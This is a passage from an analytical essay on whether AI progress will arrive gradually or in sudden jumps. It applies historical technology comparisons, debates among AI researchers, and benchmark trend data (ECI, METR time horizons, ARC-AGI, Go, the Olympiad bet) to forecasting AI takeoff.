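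Researchers also mean different things by the nuclear comparison. Some mean the discovery of fission, and others mean arms treaties or the safety rules for power plants, so a forecaster should name the event and the feature being compared. Hatz repeats two older warnings, that history cannot be rerun and that the atomic bomb is a single case. It is hard to tell from one case which of the bomb's unusual features mattered, so the tests below also draw on the other three technologies and on AI Impacts' survey.

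### Six tests

1. Do developers try to improve this measure, and do users pay for it? If so, a jump is less likely, because people will already have made the easy gains.
2. How many people and how much money are already at work on it? The more there are, the less likely a jump. A sudden rise in effort makes a change of rate more likely.
3. Does the advance rest on a new principle, or on more of a known one? A new principle makes a large jump more likely and the old trend a poor guide to its size.
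4. Did theory come before the device? If so, the first version is more likely to work well, and people can estimate the size of the jump beforehand. If not, expect several poor versions first.
5. Do people have to build each unit, or can they copy it? Copying shortens the time between the first success and wide use. It does not make a jump in ability more likely.
6. Does the product become useful only above some threshold? If so, smooth progress in ability can cause a jump in its effects.

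One answer can outweigh the rest, so the answers can't be added up into a score. The atomic bomb was a jump despite heavy spending, because it used a new source of energy. The tests also vary in how much evidence supports them. AI Impacts' survey gives some support to the test about what users pay for, while the test about theory rests on little more than the contrast between the bomb and the steam engine.

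| Test | Computing hardware | Solar power | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved on purpose and paid for? | Yes, computations per dollar | Yes, cost per watt | Yes for the cost of electricity, no for energy per kilogram of fuel | Yes for what one bomber can deliver, hardly for power per kilogram | Disputed: yes for paid work, unclear for general ability |
| Earlier effort | Large and growing | Growing, with government support | Large, with government support | Small until 1940, then enormous | Very large and growing |
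| New principle? | No, but several new components | No | Yes in 1942, no afterwards | Yes | Disputed |
| Theory first? | Mostly, for electronic machines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Built or copied? | Built in factories | Built in factories | Built on site | Built from scarce materials | Copied, but each copy needs chips to run on |
| Threshold? | For some uses | Yes, the price of rival electricity, which varies by place | Yes, a critical size and the price of rivals | Yes, a critical mass | Disputed |

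If the gradualists are right about all three disputed entries, AI looks much like computing hardware, except that people can copy AI and don't understand it as well. If their opponents are right, AI, like nuclear weapons, involves a new principle and a threshold, but it has far more effort and far less theory behind it.

### How much the effort counts

Private investment in AI in the United States reached $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026). In the 2021 discussions, Christiano argued that heavy investment makes a jump less likely, because making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and the bigger the rewards, the more people are already doing that work. In a large industry, then, people should rarely find a small idea with a big effect.

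Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said the gradualist argument requires more. Decisive AI would have to cost, say, $100 billion, several groups would have to invest $10 billion first, and that would have to buy them a large part of the benefit. He thought core research often gains little from having more than about 50 people. The investment of 2025 makes it much more plausible that several groups will spend tens of billions of dollars before anyone succeeds. But it doesn't show that a tenth of the money would buy a large part of the benefit, which depends on whether there is a threshold.

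It also matters how many of these people are trying to improve the technology rather than just using it. Shah estimated that when printing arrived, scribes were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year, which was full-time work for about 25,000 people. Presumably very few of them were looking for a faster method, so a big improvement was still there to find. AI, by contrast, has thousands of researchers whose job is to improve it.

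Yudkowsky offered a human counterexample to gradualism. He said Steve Jobs could pay almost any salary and still couldn't find someone 90 per cent as good as himself to run Apple, even though billions of people have nearly the same kind of brain. A gradualist should have expected many people to be almost as good. On the tests above, this is weak evidence, because no industry was spending money to make people like Jobs gradually better. Yudkowsky had also heard the story second-hand, and Ngo remarked that Apple's share price looked very healthy.

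### Where the threshold might be

A technology's threshold often depends on a rival, as solar power's did on the price of gas. Christiano thinks this is also true of AI that improves itself. He said in 2021 that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could improve itself with a little engineering, but much more slowly than people were improving AI. He granted that its computers might break down first. On this view, AI passes the important threshold when it starts to improve itself faster than human civilisation improves AI, and people should see slower self-improvement before then.

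Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 was not on a smooth path to human-level AI. Shah, who leans towards gradualism, accepted that particular abilities can appear abruptly, as when language models learned arithmetic. But he did not think this was very relevant, because a new ability can be too weak to matter at first, as flight was in 1903. A sudden ability is therefore a warning sign of a sudden takeoff only if it is valuable as soon as it appears.

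### Shah, Bensinger and Ngo on the use of history

The most important disputed entry in the table is whether human-level AI needs a new principle. In September 2021, Shah, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about what to expect while the answer is unknown.

Shah starts from the record of other technologies. Suppose, he said, that one technology in a list of 20 had made a sudden jump in something people care about. Someone who knew nothing else about a new technology should then give it about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same, and adjust that figure on learning something specific. He compared this to judging whether a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. You can put the chance at less than 10 per cent without knowing anything about her. You should raise it a little if you hear that she loves Halloween,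 and a lot if she runs a haunted house every year. Shah said he starts from about 5 per cent for AI and sees no detail that should move him far.

Shah gave the 5 per cent as an illustration and did not specify exactly what kind of jump it referred to. It is still a reasonable starting point, because Grace's and Sempere's data together suggest a figure between 3 and 9 per cent.

Bensinger thinks a list of inventions is the wrong place to start. Someone who walks into a bookshop, he said, should not worry that most shops don't sell books. We already have specific evidence about general intelligence, because it let humans take over the world once. Like Yudkowsky, he stresses that people learned biochemistry and particle physics with brains that had evolved for neither. He expects the effect of an AI that can do the same to depend on how such reasoning works, and he can't see why we should be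 able to infer much about it from the modest start of the steam engine or the telescope.

He did not claim that a sudden arrival was certain, and he could understand someone giving it a 25 per cent chance and thinking Yudkowsky overconfident at 90 per cent. But he was puzzled by the view that the chance is only 5 per cent because AI is a competitive industry that soon uses up good ideas. He argued that undiscovered physical facts can lead to surprises even in a perfectly efficient market.

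Shah replied that there may be some common reason why discoveries rarely have large immediate effects, even if nobody knows what it is. He also asked why human level should be a special point, since nobody expects anything unusual when a bridge first exceeds ten metres or when a conventional bomb is first big enough to demolish a football stadium. He would change his mind if general intelligence turned out to be different in kind from what neural networks do, as fission is from burning.

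Ngo took a position between them. He was fairly convinced by Bensinger's case for putting facts about intelligence first, but he listed three things that people can still learn from history:

- Different fields may have features in common. This is the use of history that Bensinger mainly attacked, though Ngo thought there could be deep similarities, perhaps in the laws of statistics.
- History shows how people make discoveries. If great leaps of insight are rare, and one route to human-level AI needs no such leap, developers are more likely to take that route.
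- History also shows how people misjudge technology. If they usually exaggerate how different a new technology is from the old one, they may be doing so with AI.

### Someone in 1800 hears about the bomb

Bensinger tested these ideas with a thought experiment. An alien tells someone in 1800 that totally new physics will one day let humans build a bomb that can destroy at least a city. How likely is it that this bomb will also ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth?

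Bensinger answers that the history of ships and buildings is almost no help, because the power of a new kind of bomb depends on the physics. Shah would start at about 5 per cent, but agreed that "totally new physics" is an important detail that should move him away from that figure and makes other technologies harder to use as a guide. The first atomic bombs did not destroy the Earth, so a low estimate would have turned out well, but one outcome can't show that the estimate was reasonable.

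Shah's method has a bigger problem if we remove the alien. Suppose someone in 1800 asked whether explosives would ever become thousands of times more powerful for their weight. Gunpowder was about a thousand years old, nothing much better had replaced it, and nobody could have named a likely cause of a jump, because the cause lay in physics that nobody had discovered. Shah is similarly reassured that nobody can name a cause for a jump in AI. The lack of a known cause is good evidence when people understand a field's principles, but much weaker evidence in AI, where developers often can't explain why their systems work. Still, giving low odds to every such jump would have been right for most technologies, and a 5 per cent chance allows for occasional jumps like the one to nuclear weapons.

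Bensinger advised reasoning about the physics, even roughly, but in 1800 the relevant physics did not exist. He suggested that the alien might add that the bomb uses processes like those in the Sun, which would give people an existing example, as the human brain does for general intelligence. Shah wondered whether people in 1800 knew that the Sun was not an ordinary fire, and they did not. The German physician Julius Mayer calculated only in the 1840s that a Sun made of coal would burn out in about 5,000 years, and he concluded that falling meteors kept it hot.

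Even a correct theory of the Sun would not have shown how violent a bomb could be. The Sun is powerful because it is enormous, and it gives off several thousand times less heat per kilogram than a human body. Its existence shows that matter stores a huge amount of energy, but not that anyone can release it all at once. Similarly, the existence of humans shows that general intelligence is possible and has enormous effects, but not how abruptly AI developers will reach it.

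Before the first test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and concluded it could not. This supports Bensinger's view that physics, once people have it, is far better for prediction than a list of inventions. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, so they cannot yet replace the base rate with a calculation.

The thought experiment also assumes the main point in dispute, because the alien announces that a new principle exists, and nobody has told us that about AI. It also relies on our knowing that the bomb worked. People in the nineteenth century could have made an equally good case that new discoveries would bring everyone a jetpack.

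Bensinger thought that Ngo's lessons about insight and bias would have been nearly worthless in 1800, because knowing that great insights are rare would not tell anyone how large the explosion would be. He is right about that, but the dispute over takeoff is also about who succeeds first and how many others are close behind. The history of effort is more useful for those questions, though the physics still matters. Bensinger pointed out that someone in 1800 had no strong reason to expect governments, rather than a lone scientist, to build the first nuclear bomb. It took a government because the materials are so hard to obtain.

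By the end, Shah accepted most of what Bensinger said about 1800, and their disagreement had shifted from method to AI itself. Shah still guessed that human-level AI doesn't require anything like totally new physics, and he was more confident of this if human-level AI arrives soon.

### Ability can move faster than use

The ease of copying AI affects how fast people adopt it more than how fast it improves. At one elite college, AI use reached 80 per cent within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) attributes this speed partly to students already having the devices they needed and free access to AI, whereas electricity took decades to spread because it required wires and machines. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, reports that 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023.

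The comparison looks less dramatic if it starts from each technology's breakthrough. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares technologies by the dates of their breakthrough, first usable product and first mass standard. For personal computers, these are the microprocessor in 1971, machines such as the Apple II in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they are AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in 2012, the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022. Both technologies took ten years to go from breakthrough to mass standard. The choice of events is debatable, but by this measure AI's spread at work has been fast, though not unprecedented.

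The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a model that passes the bar exam is not yet a reliable product for lawyers, and a reliable product won't change much until law firms reorganise their work.

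Steam power is a good precedent for the last stage. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small to affect the whole economy, and moving workers into factories took time.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep rising fast. They distinguish giving people access to a new ability, which now takes almost no time, from getting them to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. Narayanan makes a similar point about surveys in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent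 of working hours. That was enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

The best-known reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself within about ten years. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Their essay had pointed out that software for predicting people's behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, mostly still relies on decades-old statistical methods, and that a sepsis-detection tool from the health-records company Epic missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The AI Futures Project answers that doctors simply went around their institutions, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in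 which only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, so the two sides disagree even about how much people use AI now.

Small economic effects so far don't help to decide between them. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, electricity also took decades to raise productivity measurably, so a long delay is normal even for a technology that later transforms the economy. The review also explains that the next delay might be shorter because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, could learn on the job and solve some of the problems that stop organisations from using it. Regulation, legal liability and missing infrastructure would still hinder adoption.

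Narayanan and Kapoor also think that slow adoption will slow the growth of AI's abilities, because AI has to learn from experience in the real world. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could put them on the road only as fast as safety allowed. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, takes this to mean that each round of progress must wait until the last one is widely used. It also says that training AI to be superb at coding could avoid this wait, since the AI may acquire general skills that carry over to other work. The AI Futures Project adds that teenagers learn to drive within months, so self-driving cars may have taken so long because AI learned inefficiently from data rather than because of any fixed limit.

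Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's share of AI research will increase gradually. The AI Futures Project forecasts very fast growth, but also without a sudden break. The view that change will be slow is hardest to defend for AI companies, because they can use a new model internally on the day they finish it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

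Slow adoption also does not make AI an ordinary technology, since, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, something can spread slowly and still be new in kind. Nor should gradualists take much comfort from slow adoption, because Christiano's argument depends on slightly weaker AI having almost as large an effect before the strongest version arrives. If organisations take decades to use each new ability while developers add more every few months, the weaker versions will not have had time to transform anything.

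## Applying the same tests to AI's own record

Consistent scores for language models go back only a few years, so AI's record is much shorter than those of chips or explosives. It is still the most direct evidence of how AI improves, and AI Impacts' formula works for AI just as it does for bridges or bombs.

The broadest measure is the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. A simple average of scores would mean little, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and models are tested on different ones. The ECI calculation doesn't use release dates or the computing power used in training, so it doesn't force the scores to rise smoothly over time. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

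### The jump in September 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on the same day in September 2024. These are the scores of the record-setting models before them, as Epoch AI had them in September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
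| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.8 points in 15 months, or 3.0 points a year. The next 5.8 points, to o1-preview, took less than three months. At the earlier rate they would have taken 1.9 years, so o1-preview was about 1.7 years ahead of trend, and o1-mini was 2.0 years ahead. In a slightly earlier table from Epoch AI, GPT-4 is at 125.8 and o1-preview at 135.9, which makes the old trend 3.3 points a year and puts o1-preview 1.6 years ahead.

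This is far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. To reach it, o1-preview would have had to score about 161, which no model did until April 2026.

The old trend is a very weak basis for the calculation, though. It covers only 15 months, and the uncertainty in GPT-4's score is more than twice the gain over that period. It also begins with a model that stayed in the lead for about a year, which makes progress look slow. If we start from Claude 3 Opus instead, the record was rising by 11 points a year and o1-preview was only about three months ahead. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, the jump was equal to half a year of progress, but Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The true figure could be from a few months to about two years.

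### A faster trend

Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, against 6 for models that don't reason, and this lasting change in rate mattered more than the jump. A forecaster who extended the old trend of 3 points a year from June 2024 would have expected a record of about 136 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, almost nine years ahead of the forecast. The jump accounted for less than two of those years. The score was also about three years ahead of the trend of 6 points a year.

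After OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, no new record up to June 2026 beat the previous one by much more than three points, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate. As with computing between 1985 and 1995, a forecaster could have been badly wrong even though no single advance was very surprising.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to part of the data and testing how well each predicted later results. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of maths tests, and WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. On the first three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning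 models. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up.

Several accelerating curves also predicted the first three measures well, so the data cannot show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. Those three measures mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have concentrated on training models on such tasks by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts. The speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check. WeirdML is weak evidence for this, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

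Researchers also disagree about when the change came. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which would count against the idea that reasoning models caused it. But when scores jump, a fit made of connected line segments, like Nordhaus's regression for early computers, may bend too early because it has to climb gradually to the higher scores.

### Time horizons

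METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's old estimate, from models released between 2019 and 2025, was that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly threefold a year. Its January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since the start of 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in a little under four months. The old estimate includes some of the faster period, so the real change was probably larger than the difference between the old and new figures.

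GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes in August 2025. At seven months per doubling, that sixtyfold gain would have taken about 41 months. It took 29, so GPT-5 was about a year ahead of the old trend, but the gain came through a series of models.

The steps between models can be large too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. Ten weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. That put it six to eight months ahead of trend at the old pace, but only a month or two ahead at the faster pace since 2024. The six-to-eight-month range reflects a correction METR made in March 2026, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

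METR may no longer be able to detect a jump with these tasks. In January, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026) and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. By February, it was calling the enlarged set nearly saturated. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures and on how far the fitted curve extends beyond the data. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". A model that could do month-long tasks might get a similar estimate.

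Gaps in the record also make small jumps harder to judge. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running list of results, says that some releases may never be measured because staff time is limited. When a release is missing from the list, two ordinary steps can look like one big one.

### Why ten years is the wrong threshold for AI

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold works for fields that improve slowly. For a measure that doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump means a gain of

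2^(120 ÷ 7), or about 140,000-fold.

If one model could do one-hour tasks, the next would have to do tasks that take a person about 70 working years. With a doubling time of four months, the next model's tasks would have to be about a billion times as long as the first's.

The comparison with nuclear weapons shows how hard this test is to meet. A 2,500-fold jump in METR's measure, as large as Fat Man's in explosive power, would take AI from one-hour tasks to tasks that take more than a year. AI Impacts would not count that jump, because at seven months per doubling it amounts to only about six and a half years of progress, even though almost everyone would call it a sudden leap.

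So the absence of a ten-year jump in AI is very weak evidence for gradualism. A better test is how much a jump shortens the time people have to prepare. A one-year jump in METR's measure is about a threefold gain at the old pace, and an eightfold gain if the measure doubles every four months. That would be tiny compared with the atomic bomb's jump of 7,000 years, but someone who planned to have a safety method ready a year before it was needed would lose that whole year.

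### Why percentage scores exaggerate

News about AI usually reports the percentage of a test that a model gets right, and these scores often jump. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

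Percentages can leap like this even when ability rises steadily. In the statistical model that Epoch AI uses for its maths index, the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where a determines how sharply the question separates weak systems from strong ones. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* draws whole benchmarks the same way. Suppose ability goes up by the same amount every year:

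| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99.3% |

The score rises by 46 percentage points between the third and fourth years, but by only four between the fifth and sixth. Someone watching the percentages would see a breakthrough followed by stagnation.

Odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) correct for this, because in the formula a fixed gain in ability always multiplies the odds by the same number. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds for the best score roughly tripled every month from March to September, even though the score itself rose by about 7 percentage points a month until July and 24 a month after that. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the choice of scale. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, though, and they don't cover the years before the test existed.

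Part of the leap also comes from how benchmarks are designed. Benchmark creators choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero. Once models score close to 100 per cent, the test can't measure further improvement, and researchers replace it with a harder one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9 per cent and the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, with 98 per cent.

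The same model scored both 99.9 per cent and 62.7 per cent on the same day because it was run with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model remembers. The lower score came from a standard harness, so it is the one to compare with the scores of other companies' models.

Converting percentages into odds doesn't remove every leap. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a simulated test of robot control in November 2026, up from 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, released in September. On a coding test, the score rose from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent. The odds of success rose almost fivefold on the robot test but less than twofold on the coding test. Particular abilities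 can therefore improve abruptly even when broader measures do not.

### Go as a possible ten-year jump

The board game Go may be the best example of a discontinuity in AI. Christiano analyzed it in September 2021, after Yudkowsky had repeatedly cited DeepMind's Go programs as evidence of sudden progress.

Elo ratings are a natural unit for players' strength, because the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Christiano thought Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. DeepMind's best program of 2017 was about 3,200 points stronger than the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the program was 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for extra computing power, and a bit more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. His final estimate was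 still about ten years, up from five at first. Ten years is roughly AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump.

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the calculation at first, because Christiano had started with another unit, the number of extra stones a weaker player gets as a handicap. He worried that someone had searched for a scale on which the history looked smooth. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before DeepMind's success.

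Christiano attributed the jump to two things: very few people had been trying to build strong Go programs, and DeepMind's team put in far more work than anyone before it. If he is right, Go resembles the Paris Gun more than the computer industry. But it also shows that a well-funded company can take up a neglected problem and get ten years ahead of everyone else, and nobody has a list of the AI problems that are still neglected.

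### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet because both expected AI to look fairly ordinary in the near future. They eventually recorded different forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano thought there was less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was more than 16 per cent.

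In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, though they spent up to three days on some problems and people had to translate the questions into a formal language first. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35, the minimum for gold that year. Their models worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. The contest's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers. Neither model solved the sixth problem. Christiano had separately given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and none did.

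Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better, but the bet should not change anyone's mind much. Neither man had thought gold likely, though Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had thought them equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

The result is even weaker evidence about smoothness, because the bet was about a date. A steady but fast trend would reach gold by 2025, and so would a slow trend with a jump at the end. The scores rose in a year from one point below the gold mark to exactly on it, which doesn't look like a jump, but the method changed completely in that time. Christiano had said in early 2022 that losing would raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from about 30 to about 50 per cent, since it would suggest that concentrated engineering effort matters more than the steady growth of models. The contest scores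 alone don't seem to justify so large a change.

He had expected AI to improve predictably as well as continuously. Progress on the broad measures has been fairly continuous, but the bet showed that he underestimated how fast AI would improve in mathematics. A forecaster extending the ECI trend from mid-2024 would have underestimated AI progress more generally.

### Results from late 2026

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI in September 2026. The trend that Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June gives 165.3 for the same date, less than a point lower. Lee also scores maths and software engineering separately. Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A forecaster who followed only maths would have seen more progress than one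 who followed only software.

The same trend projects a record of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent range from 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that month, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. OpenAI said the new Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the old one on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

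These two models now lead the ECI, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical method on 4 November. Scores calculated before and after that date may differ because of the method rather than the models, so a forecaster should recalculate the whole series before calling any gap from the trend a jump.

METR has also been looking for a change in the pace of progress inside AI companies. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, describes a METR finding, subject to many uncertainties, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the company's pace of AI progress. If that is right and other companies see similar gains, the ECI should soon start rising faster than 14 points a year.

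### What each side makes of the record

Gradualists can point out that no model has been more than about two years ahead of trend on the ECI, and that rivals catch up quickly. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This is roughly what Christiano's argument implies for an industry in which many well-funded companies can see the same opportunity. Short leads don't rule out jumps, since competitors could all copy the same breakthrough, as they did with reasoning models. But short leads do make it less likely that one company would stay far ahead of its rivals for long.

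Gradualists can also attribute the change in rate to a change in effort. Companies had been spending little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending very quickly. *METR Time Horizons* expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of total spending and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest. The ECI showed no such slowdown up to September 2026.

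Their critics object that the ECI would hide many of the jumps that matter. It averages over dozens of tests, so an abrupt gain in one ability, perhaps the ability to do AI research, barely moves it. The critics can also say that the 2024 speed-up surprised people who relied on the trend, and that a curve that looks smooth two years later didn't help anyone planning at the time.

Yudkowsky's main claim is about a threshold that AI has not yet reached, and smooth progress below it is compatible with his view. Readings from the Chicago pile also levelled off after every step except the last. Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky's view was hard to test because he offered few predictions about how AI would look different before the end. The complaint is fair, but the record so far still isn't evidence about what happens at the threshold.

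Results on real work are consistent with such a threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A gradualist would expect successive models to come closer to that standard and to be worth more each time. A critic would say that a person still has to check and redo work that falls just below the standard, so most of the value may arrive with the first model that meets it.
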